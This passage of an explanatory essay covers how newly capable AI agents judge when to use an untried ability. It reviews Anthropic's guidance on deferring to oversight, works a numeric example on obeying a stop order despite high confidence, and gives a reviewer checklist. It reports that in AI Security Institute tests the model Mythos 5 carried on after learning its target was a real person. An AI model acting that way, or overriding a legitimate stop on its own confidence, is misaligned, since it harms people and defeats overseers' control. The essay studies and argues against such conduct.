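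Pessimism creates a more basic problem for a newly capable agent. The theorem covers any event that has never happened, beneficial or harmful, and the first use of a new ability is such an event. A sufficiently pessimistic operator would therefore probably never make the first live repair. It would wait for its mentor to make one, and if the mentor couldn't, the ability would go unused. Such pessimism suits an agent that is learning what its mentor can already do, but it is much less useful to one whose new ability exceeds the mentor's. In that situation, the agent's mistakes may also be hardest for anyone else to foresee.

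### Anthropic's guidance for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful AI behaviour to harmful values, a lack of the wisdom to act well, or limited knowledge, including a model's limited knowledge of itself and its context. A well-meaning and able model can therefore still do harm by misjudging its own competence or its situation.

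Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing rules, except where errors would be very costly, a model's own judgment may not be robust enough, or the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Human oversight is one of the areas where it is firmest. During the current period of AI development, Claude should avoid undermining appropriate oversight and should rank this above its other values, even when it is confident in its reasoning. Claude does not have to obey every instruction, but it should not act to defeat a legitimate check, such as an instruction to stop.

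The plant example shows why the operator's confidence shouldn't decide whether it obeys. Suppose the operator is 95% sure that it is good, and the overseer, who errs 20% of the time, tells it to stop. After taking the order into account, the operator is still 83% sure and values going ahead at about +0.10. If it should have started at 70%, the true value of going ahead is −1.73. The operator should therefore obey if, having heard the order, it sees more than about a 5% chance that it was this overconfident. It would be unwise to let the operator estimate that chance itself, because an overconfident agent will tend to underestimate it too.

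Stopping is also usually less risky than obeying an order to act, because it tends to leave other options open. An agent therefore has a reason to defer more readily to a veto than to a command, though stopping halfway through a repair could be dangerous.

The document describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 carried on after learning that its target was a real person. Guidance like this therefore works best alongside controls that do not depend on the model following it, such as Carey's separate shutdown module.

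### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can't judge a newly capable agent's decision by the outcome alone, because even the poor operator succeeds at four repairs in five. The reviewer can check five things instead.

1. The record: how many comparable attempts the agent had made, who counted the failures, and whether the agent stated its chance of success before each one.
2. The test conditions: which difficulties of real use the trials left out, whether anyone helped, and whether the agent changed its method partway through.
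3. The harm estimate: whether it covered irreversible losses, harm to outsiders and failures nobody had listed, and whether the agent had confirmed that the action was not a rehearsal.
4. The threshold: what chance of success the stakes required once the cost of abstaining was included, and how large an error in the estimates would have reversed the decision.
5. Who else could have decided: whether a more reliable judge was available, what asking would have cost, and whether others with the same option had already declined it.
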